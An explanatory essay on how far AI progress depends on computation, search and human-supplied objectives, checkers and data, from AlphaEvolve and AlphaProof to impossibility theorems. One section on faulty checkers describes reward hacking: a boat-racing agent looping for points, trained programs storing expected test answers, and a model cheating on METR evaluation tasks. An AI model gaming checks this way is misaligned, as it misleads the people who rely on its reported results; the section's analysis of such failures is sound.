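In 2020 Google researchers used search to find learning algorithms in a project called AutoML-Zero. Each candidate was a short program with one part for setting up variables, one for making predictions and one for learning. It could use only basic mathematical operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. The search kept a population of programs. At each step it picked the best program from a random sample, added a randomly changed copy to the population and discarded the oldest program. Starting from empty programs, it rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method of training them. On a task of telling apart two kinds of small pictures, the best program was right about 84% of the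 time, compared with 82% for a simple network designed by people. But random changes rarely improve a program, so this kind of search produces programs far less complex than modern systems.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, replaces random changes with suggestions from a language model. The user supplies a program and a function that scores it. AlphaEvolve gives the language model some of the best programs so far, prompts it for a change, runs the new program and stores it with its score. Because the suggestions are much better than random ones, thousands of them can be enough, which makes it practical to use around 100 hours of computing time to test a single candidate. Google has not published the total computation used.

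AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another program it found sped up one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%.

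This last result creates a feedback loop, since Gemini models had suggested the changes. The loop is weak because the language model does not learn from the scores during the search and the gain is only 1%. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better algorithms already reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three per year, mostly through many small improvements. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress.

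Another Google DeepMind team reported in *Nature* in October 2025 that a machine had discovered a better learning rule than any designed by people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a formula written by researchers turns an agent's experience into targets for its next predictions. Here, a second neural network produced the targets. Many agents used it to learn Atari games, and the team then adjusted the network in ways that would have increased those agents' reward. Some of the agents' predictions had no meaning assigned in advance, so the second network could also determine what the agents should predict.

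The search used 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours. On the 57 Atari games, the rule it found outperformed all published rules, including MuZero's. The search had used those same games, so the stronger evidence is that the rule also beat published methods on 16 games the search had not used. A second version, developed on 103 games and other environments, worked better still on unfamiliar tasks. This fits Sutton's advice to build in only the methods of discovery, and extends it, because the learning rule was itself discovered. People still chose the training games, the form of the networks and the procedure for improving the rule.

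### AI systems that do AI research

The largest version of the loop would include all of AI research. Better AI systems would help researchers find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI systems.

Models have improved quickly at narrow research tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. But in September 2026 the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

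These findings are compatible, because the first measures how fast one program runs and the second measures how fast a company makes progress. Speeding up one part of the work also has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a research project's time, and AI cuts that time to a tenth. The project still takes 60% + 4% = 64% of its original time, so research is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, research would be less than 1.7 times as fast. The remaining work includes choosing what to study, waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what their results mean.

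The feedback sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research by a larger factor than the one by which the next improvement gets harder. Suppose one doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much work. If every doubling makes researchers 1.2 times as fast, the next one takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 15 months, and progress slows down. If every doubling makes them twice as fast, the next one takes 9 months and the one after that less than 7. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. *From AGI to ASI* calls this pattern hyperbolic growth, and adds that in a finite world, obstacles normally slow such growth long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows when that slowdown would happen in AI research.

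Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that this feedback is not yet self-sustaining. Faster progress alone would not disprove their conclusion, because companies are also adding resources. According to *From AGI to ASI*, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times per year over the last decade, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as a year earlier. A clear sign of self-sustaining feedback would be equal improvements arriving at ever shorter intervals with the same number of researchers and the same amount of computation.

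## What must people still specify?

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, and Google DeepMind's project of October 2025 found even its learning rule by search. In both cases people still chose the games and decided what counted as winning. Anyone who builds a system that relies on computation has to supply six things:

- *Objective*: what the system is supposed to achieve.
- *Checker*: the procedure that decides whether it has done so.
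- *Environment*: the real or simulated place where it acts and sees the results.
- *Training data*: the text, pictures or problems it learns from.
- *Network design*: the structure of the network and the settings for training it.
- *Surrounding software*: the programs that run the trained model, such as a tree search or a store for its notes.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaProof, which proves theorems | A language model that writes programs |
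|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Win at Go | Prove or disprove a statement | Do what the user wants |
| Checker | The rules of Go | The proof checker Lean | Software tests |
| Environment | A simulated board | Lean | A computer with files and tools |
| Training data | None from people | Text and about a million problems | Text, code and practice tasks |
| Network design | A network that fits the board's grid | A language model | A language model |
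| Surrounding software | Tree search | Tree search | A program that carries out the model's commands |

For Go and for proofs, the checker tests exactly the objective. Software tests only approximate what a user wants, so a program can pass all of them and still be useless.

### AlphaProof and exact checking

Computers can check a mathematical proof completely if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A Lean user states a theorem, which becomes the first goal, and then enters steps that solve goals or replace them with simpler ones. Lean rejects any step that does not follow logically. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, the user can split the goal into two cases. If n is even, then n = 2k and n² + n = 2(2k² + k). If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 and n² + n = 2(2k + 1)(k + 1). Both results are multiples of 2, which solves the remaining goals and completes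 the proof.

Theorem proving in Lean therefore resembles a single-player board game. The position is the list of remaining goals, a move is a proof step, and the player wins by clearing the list. AlphaProof plays this game by combining a language model that suggests steps with AlphaZero's search and training methods. It searches for a proof or a disproof of each problem, and Lean checks the result (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). The language model trains on every proof that passes and can then solve harder problems.

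This loop needs a large supply of formal problems, and people have written few of them. Google DeepMind therefore trained one of its Gemini models to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this produced 80 million formal problems, an average of 80 versions of each original. A bad translation does little harm in training because it is still an exact statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. In a competition, however, a bad translation would make AlphaProof solve the wrong problem.

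Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. This time people translated the problems by hand. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of a problem and trained on them until it could prove the original. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems.

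*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two newer provers, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students in the United States and Canada. People still wrote the problems and most of Lean's library of known mathematics, but they did not have to know the solutions.

### Proofs that only people can check

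In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results found by a model that can produce proofs faster than anyone formalises them. The same model also wrote a Lean version of each result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices the company charged for an existing model.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean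 proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* recounts. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but they reflect only errors found within a day and serious enough for withdrawal. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Checking by hand is slow, partly because some of the manuscripts are badly written. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who could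 not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

Formalising a research paper is hard work too. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised two papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of the papers took 8,513 lines of Lean, with 111 lemmas and theorems. A commercial system failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the statement that someone typed in. For example, Lean's ordinary whole numbers start at zero, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. A user who forgets this and writes a theorem about a − b may prove a statement that is true for Lean's subtraction but false or trivial in ordinary arithmetic. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) tries to catch such mistakes by having a language model translate the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the original problem.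 This helps, but the model can also make mistakes in the comparison.

Lean also cannot determine whether a result is worth having. *LeanMarathon* cites a Google DeepMind study of 200 proposed solutions to Erdős problems, only 13 of which were "meaningfully correct", and suggests that Lean proofs would close the gap between proposed and correct solutions. They would eliminate faulty arguments, but not arguments that correctly prove something other than what Erdős meant to ask. Lean proofs also cannot show that a solution is new. In January 2026 mathematicians credited a model with solving Erdős Problem 397, but according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem had already been set as an exercise for Chinese Olympiad team candidates in 2012.

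### Can machines learn whatever people can check?

AlphaProof succeeded on a task with an almost perfect checker. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turns this kind of success into a general rule. His *verifier's law* holds that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how easily people or programs can verify solutions. He lists five conditions that make training easy:

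1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions and not only accept or reject them.

A sudoku puzzle takes minutes to solve and seconds to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Some answers are much harder to check than to produce. Wei writes that anyone can quickly invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. People can make checking easier by doing work in advance, as when a teacher prepares an answer key, which moves part of their effort from solving the problem to building the checker.

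Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* (November 2025) that traditional software automates tasks whose method people can specify, such as bookkeeping, while neural networks automate tasks whose result people can verify, because a network can practise them. He says practice requires an environment where the system can start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward. He expects skill at other tasks to come from imitation or from *generalisation*, which means doing well on tasks unlike those in training. Karpathy and Wei both use this difference in verifiability to explain why AI is "jagged", or far better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder.

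Wei's evidence for verifier's law is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that people have proposed. But he points out that benchmarks become popular only if they are easy to check, which weakens the evidence because few of them cover tasks that are hard to check. The law also depends on its fifth condition. Anyone with a computer can check in a fraction of a second whether two numbers multiply to give a certain 617-digit number, but the check doesn't show how close a wrong guess was. Nobody has a practical way to find the factors of such numbers on today's computers, and many encryption systems depend on this. Minsky and McCarthy saw that a test is much more useful for search if it also measures partial success.

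Writing the checker may be the hardest part. A response to Karpathy from the technology publisher O'Reilly suggests that verification might be harder than training the models. Alperen Keles argues that two programmers would write different tests for the same system, because each has to decide which facts about the program matter. Most software therefore has no single correct checker.

Where no exact test exists, builders can train a second network to imitate human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to give each answer a score so that:

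probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the network predicts that 73% of people would prefer A. The scores then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. This method extends training to essays and advice, but the reward measures what people like on a quick reading, which may differ from what is true or useful.

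Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic in February 2026. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that models already transfer substantial skill from tasks that people can verify to tasks that people cannot. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". His only basic doubt concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Patel objected that this doubt was odd for someone who believed in generalisation, since people improve at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that generalisation could be partial, and that models might master all the verifiable tasks but only some of the others.

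The claim that some skill carries over from checkable tasks to other work is well supported, but Amodei's near-certainty about novels and missions to Mars goes well beyond the published results. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems with proofs in ordinary language, which no program could check exactly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that former medallists graded these proofs for OpenAI, and that a Google DeepMind model earned the same score with official certification. But proofs are close to the checkable tasks on which such models train, and neither company has published enough about the training to show how much skill carried over. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics and programming did little for its writing.

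### When the checker is wrong

*Reward misspecification* occurs when a system's reward differs from what its builders want, so that the system can earn more reward by doing something they did not intend. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race.

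A small flaw in a checker matters more when the task is hard. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If a model gets half of its 100,000 answers right, the checker accepts 50,000 correct answers and 500 wrong ones, so 99% of the rewards go to correct answers. If the problems are harder and only 100 of the 100,000 answers are right, the checker accepts those 100 and 999 wrong ones. Then 91% of the rewards go to mistakes, and training makes those mistakes more common.

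Training can also exploit flaws in the tests that a person would never notice. Someone who writes tests for a sorting program has to anticipate every program that training might produce, including one that stores the expected answers and sorts nothing, whereas a programmer only has to write one program that works. Adding more tests makes this kind of cheating harder but rarely rules it out. Lean is unusual because its check works for every possible proof, barring errors in Lean itself.

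Faulty checkers also affect the measurement of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR defines the length as the time that skilled people need for the task, so a model with a horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The estimate comes from fitting a curve, which one can write as:

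chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With k = 0.5 and a horizon of two hours, a model would complete about 67% of half-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

In June 2026 METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. An invented example shows how the same runs can lead to such different figures. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times:

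| How the evaluator scores cheating | Success rate | Time horizon if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | 9 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 4 of 7, or 57% | 36 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | 109 hours |

The best way to count cheating depends on the question. Someone who wants to rely on the model's work should count it as failure, because the model did not do the task. But this may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. A month earlier it had said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, which would exclude the two higher figures in any case.

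### Environments, networks and surrounding software

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. A single robot that needed one minute per attempt would take more than nine years to make that many attempts. It would also wear out, and someone would have to put everything back in place after each attempt. Builders therefore prefer to train robots and self-driving cars in simulators, where thousands of copies can practise at once.

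Writing a simulator of the physical world takes much more knowledge than writing out the rules of Go. Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed discuss this problem in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, points out that several newer companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation and then adapt them to real roads, apparently with success. Javed replies that large teams of engineers built those simulators and had to correct them each time a car behaved differently on the road. He would instead let the system learn a simulator from its own experience, so that it could correct the errors itself. MuZero learned a model this way for board games and Atari, but it still needed the actual games to supply its experience.

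People also choose the network's structure and the settings for training it. Some of these choices build in knowledge about the data, as convolution does for photographs, while others only keep the network's numbers from becoming too large or too small. If each of a network's 100 layers makes its signals 10% larger, they end up nearly 14,000 times their original size. If each layer makes them 10% smaller, less than 0.003% is left. Either way, the network is very hard to train. Engineers prevent this with *normalisation*, which rescales the signals as they pass through the network. Designing it requires no understanding of language or chess, so Sutton would readily allow it.

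The software around a language model can matter as much as the difference between two generations of models. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. On a long task, a program called a *harness* has to determine what the model receives at each step, which tools it may use and which earlier observations to keep.

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026 the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

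The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with other models, and the foundation uses it that way. The higher figure is also useful for judging what the complete system can do. Keeping track of earlier observations helps in almost any long task, so features that do this are general methods, not built-in knowledge of the games. But people designed those features, and without them the score did not reflect a large part of Astra's ability.

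### Human text as a kind of specification

Nobody can write an exact objective for "a helpful answer in good English". Language models learned to produce such answers from billions of sentences that show what people say in different situations. This text works as a specification by example, though the people who wrote it didn't intend it as one. It contains their errors and prejudices as well as their knowledge.

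The choice of training text matters a great deal. Amodei recalls that GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, learned from about a billion words of fiction and did not predict other kinds of text well. OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-2, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, a much broader collection, and the model began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough statistical calculation that nobody had taught it.

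Amodei includes data in what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, an idea he dates to 2017. It holds that clever new techniques matter very little, and that progress depends on seven ingredients:

1. the amount of computation
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. an objective that keeps working as the system grows, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
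6. normalisation
7. *conditioning*, which also keeps the calculations numerically stable

Amodei describes this as basically the same hypothesis as Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". His list is less about computation than its name suggests, since only two of the seven ingredients, the amount of computation and the length of training, are computation in themselves. People have to collect or design the other five, though most of them serve many tasks at once. He reports that performance now rises steadily with reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks, as it did earlier with training on text. Anthropic has not published the measurements behind this claim and has a financial interest in it.

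### Do language models follow Sutton's lesson?

Sutton himself has doubts about language models. In 2025 he told Patel that they imitate what people say and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. In the 2026 interview he called them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They turned enormous amounts of computation into ability, but they may become a negative example because they depend on human knowledge, and the internet is finite. He also objects that a model's parameters stay fixed once people start using it, so it "doesn't learn at all anymore".

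Companies could try to get past the limits of internet data by training on *synthetic data*, which programs generate. Sutton calls this a big mistake because of the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. The world contains many other agents, so no agent can model it completely. Each must rely on approximations that suit its present surroundings and keep learning as those change. A simulator or data generator is also much smaller than the world, and someone must decide what goes into it. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would need to understand much of the problem before they could generate useful training data for the drone.

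The hypothesis is hard to dispute as a statement about the world, but synthetic data can still be useful. Pilots learn from flight simulators that omit nearly everything about the world. Omissions matter only if they affect the task. A program generated AlphaProof's 80 million formal problems, and this was harmless in mathematics because Lean could check every proof, whereas the only way to check how a drone handles wind is to fly it.

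Patel also objects, in terms that Sutton might accept, that a machine with the core of human learning would not need expensive custom-made environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei answers that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise, as GPT-2 did with text, rather than to teach every skill separately. He admits it is puzzling that models learn from trillions of words when people do not. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million, and a model trained on 10 trillion words learns from about 45,000 times as many. Amodei suggests that training is partly like evolution, which gave people brains with much of their structure already in place, and partly like learning within a lifetime.

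Karpathy made a similar comparison in October 2025. A zebra can run soon after it is born, so it clearly does not learn to run from rewards alone. Evolution prepared it, and he regards training on text as a crude, practical substitute for evolution. He thinks language models follow Sutton's lesson in practice, because they improve with more computation, but not in its pure form, because people write the text they start from and prepare many of the tasks they train on afterwards.

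Patel argued in the same month that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. DeepSeek's results support him. Its model could learn from rewards because imitating text had already taught it to solve some of the problems. Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was a necessary step towards other sources of energy. Human games played a similar role for AlphaGo, and its successor learned without them.

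Sutton is right that language models depend on human text and that their parameters normally do not change in use. Amodei points out that they can still learn within their context, which may hold a million words or parts of words. For example, a model can read the manual for an unfamiliar program and then use the program. But it loses that skill when the manual leaves its context, unless the surrounding software stores notes or someone retrains the model.

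It is less clear whether this dependence will hold models back. In mathematics, models have begun to produce proofs that were not in their training text, so human knowledge has not set a firm limit where an exact checker exists. Elsewhere there is less evidence that models can go beyond what people know, and Sutton's warning is more convincing. But his alternative has less evidence behind it than the systems he criticises, since no machine has yet acquired broad abilities from its own experience without human text. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build one. Their goal is a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts.

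If they succeed, the machine will make its own simulators and people will no longer have to supply the text, but they will still have to supply a reward. Evolution gave animals hunger and pain as rough guides to survival, but nobody has a ready-made signal for what people want from a machine. A system that learned everything from experience would have no human examples from which to learn what its builders meant, so an error in the reward might do more damage than in a language model.

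## Do impossibility theorems rule out the computational route?

A system with a sound objective, good data and a reliable checker can still fail if no feasible amount of computation would let it learn the task. Legg's theorem ruled out short predictors that learn everything, but some other results look more damaging. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method is better than any other on average. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) challenges the computational route more directly, claiming to prove that no machine can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data.

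### No free lunch

Suppose a learner sees the labels of two objects, a and b, and has to predict the label of a third, c. Each label is 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to label the three objects. One learner, Copy, predicts that c has the same label as b. Another, Flip, predicts the opposite.

| a | b | c | Copy | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
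| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule would do better. For any labels of a and b, exactly two labellings fit, one with c = 0 and one with c = 1, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other.

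Search has the same problem. Suppose the label 1 marks a solution, and a program checks the objects one at a time until it finds one. It succeeds on the first check in four of the eight labellings, on the second in two and on the third in one. The remaining labelling has no solution. These counts are the same for every order of checking, even if the program uses earlier results to choose the next object. David Wolpert and William Macready proved general versions of both results in the 1990s.

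The theorems' averages count all labellings equally, so they don't show that every field needs its own purpose-built method. Some people do read them that way, and that reading would count against Sutton. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 photographs "cat" or "not cat", and in nearly all of them the labels have nothing to do with the pictures. Fewer than one in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than the full list of labels. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd to assume, in any real situation, that all observations are equally likely.

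The tie between Copy and Flip disappears once some labellings are more common than others. If 000 and 111 each occur a quarter of the time, and the other six a twelfth of the time each, Copy is right in ¼ + ¼ + 1/12 + 1/12 = ⅔ of cases and Flip in ⅓. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) showed that a general preference for simple labellings, similar to Solomonoff's weighting of programs, is enough to learn from data that has a short description, even if the learner doesn't know in advance what kind of pattern the data contains.

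Their ideal learner can't run on a computer, so the result leaves open whether practical programs have a suitable preference. Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that neural networks have one, and that the problems people care about share much of the structure that networks favour. In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and even untrained language models with random parameters tended to produce simple sequences.

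No theorem guarantees that the world is orderly enough for the computational route to work. People know this only from experience, and their own learning depends on the same order. If all possible problems were equally likely in the real world, children could not learn anything either.

### Hard in the worst case

Computer scientists call a method fast, or *polynomial*, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. At n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can confirm a "yes" given the right evidence. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the salesman's shortest route is NP-hard.

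Most specialists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method of solution, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post about recent mathematical proofs by AI, predicts that neither people nor machines will settle the question in the writer's lifetime.

The best-known NP-hard problem is *satisfiability*, which means finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Suppose a host has to choose guests under these conditions:

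- Ann or Ben must come.
- If Ann comes, Cara must come.
- If Ben comes, Cara must come.
- Ann and Cara can't both come.

A solver might start by inviting Ann. Cara must then come, which breaks the last condition. The solver records a new condition, "Ann does not come", which eliminates four of the eight possible guest lists at once. Ben and Cara must then come, and all the conditions hold.

Modern solvers work much like this. They guess a value, follow its forced consequences and turn each contradiction into a new condition, so that they don't repeat the mistake elsewhere. Engineers use them to check chip designs with hundreds of thousands of variables or more. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers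 up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, yet the calculation took about two days on 800 processors.

The same solvers can fail on much smaller problems. Anyone can see that 21 pigeons don't fit into 20 holes with one pigeon per hole. As a satisfiability problem, this has only 420 variables, but the number of steps the basic method needs to prove it grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

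NP-hardness therefore rules out a method that is fast on every case, but the cases people need to solve may still be easy. A hard problem can contain a whole family of easy cases. For example, each of the host's conditions involves only two guests, and one method quickly solves every problem of that kind, however many guests there are. With three guests per condition, the problem is NP-hard.

Worst-case results are still useful as warnings. In a discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter gives the example of Bayesian networks, diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on each other. Simple methods of reasoning with them are theoretically satisfying, but the computation they need grows so steeply that nobody will reach general intelligence just by running them on bigger computers.

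### A claimed proof that machines can't learn to act like people

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants to build human-level AI from examples of human behaviour. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which gives a probability to each pairing of a situation with something people might do in it. A string of n bits describes each situation, and only some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, for which:

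chance of a human-like response ≥ (number of human-like behaviours ÷ number of possible behaviours) + ε

The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 16 of 1,024 behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 1.6% of the time. With n = 1,000 and ε = 1/n, the program has to succeed only 1.7% of the time.

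The engineer has other advantages. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone invents, and she knows that a suitable program exists, because van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation. Her method is even allowed to fail on most attempts. Real engineers have a harder job, so van Rooij and colleagues treat the difficulty of hers as a lower limit on the difficulty of theirs.

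Their proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples that each consist of a string x and a single bit y, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always predicts y from x, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than a minute margin. For strings of 1,000 bits, the margin could be about one in 3 billion. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is intractable, under standard assumptions. The argument then runs as follows:

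1. Suppose the engineer has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If the method works only once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts will include a success with a probability of 99.3%.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none.

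The engineer's method would thus solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist. They infer that human-level AI is not inevitable, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only in careless tests. In their view, the same applies to broad abilities such as language and perception. Engineers also could not learn the parts of a mind separately and assemble them, because that would be a fast method for the whole.

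### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the flaw is in the second step. The engineer needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof gives the method samples from any source. A method could learn well from people and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance without contradicting Hirahara.

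The proof is valid if D can be any distribution, but then it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which Leslie Valiant had already established in 1984. The conclusion would be important if D described human behaviour, but the proof doesn't establish it for that case because it ignores how highly structured human behaviour is. For example, a record of people's chess moves contains almost no illegal ones. Ignoring such structure is like concluding that the host's problem is hard because satisfiability is hard in general.

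Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out something machines have already done. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" throughout, every step works as well as before, and the conclusion is that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs. AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. Go provides an example with human behaviour itself, because Silver and colleagues trained a network on expert games that predicted moves far better than chance.

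A defender could correctly answer that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at any particular size can't refute it. But this also weakens the conclusion, because a theorem about growth can't show that the situations people face are already too complex for machines to handle.

Someone might also try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the training data include the written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, the program is certain to fail, but the failure is uninteresting. For the repair to work, such cases would also have to make up nearly all human behaviour, because otherwise a program could fail on every one of them and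 still beat chance on average.

Guerzhoy sees two further obstacles to repairing the proof. Somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, and the proof would have to cover learning methods that happen to suit human data, as convolution suits photographs. He claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn to match people.

### Where the argument stands

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original theorem. That year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun would die before anyone created human-level AI through machine learning. They don't address the objection in the main text, and it seems nobody has published a repair of the proof. Guerzhoy is right on the central point, and until someone repairs the proof, the theorem gives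 no reason to think that human-level AI is out of reach.

One of his later arguments, in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026), is less convincing. He points out that a physical process on Earth produced beings who use language. If producing such beings were intractable, then either P = NP or evolution succeeded through an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks no feasible process could produce a mind. But evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behaviour, so its success doesn't show that a machine could learn that way.

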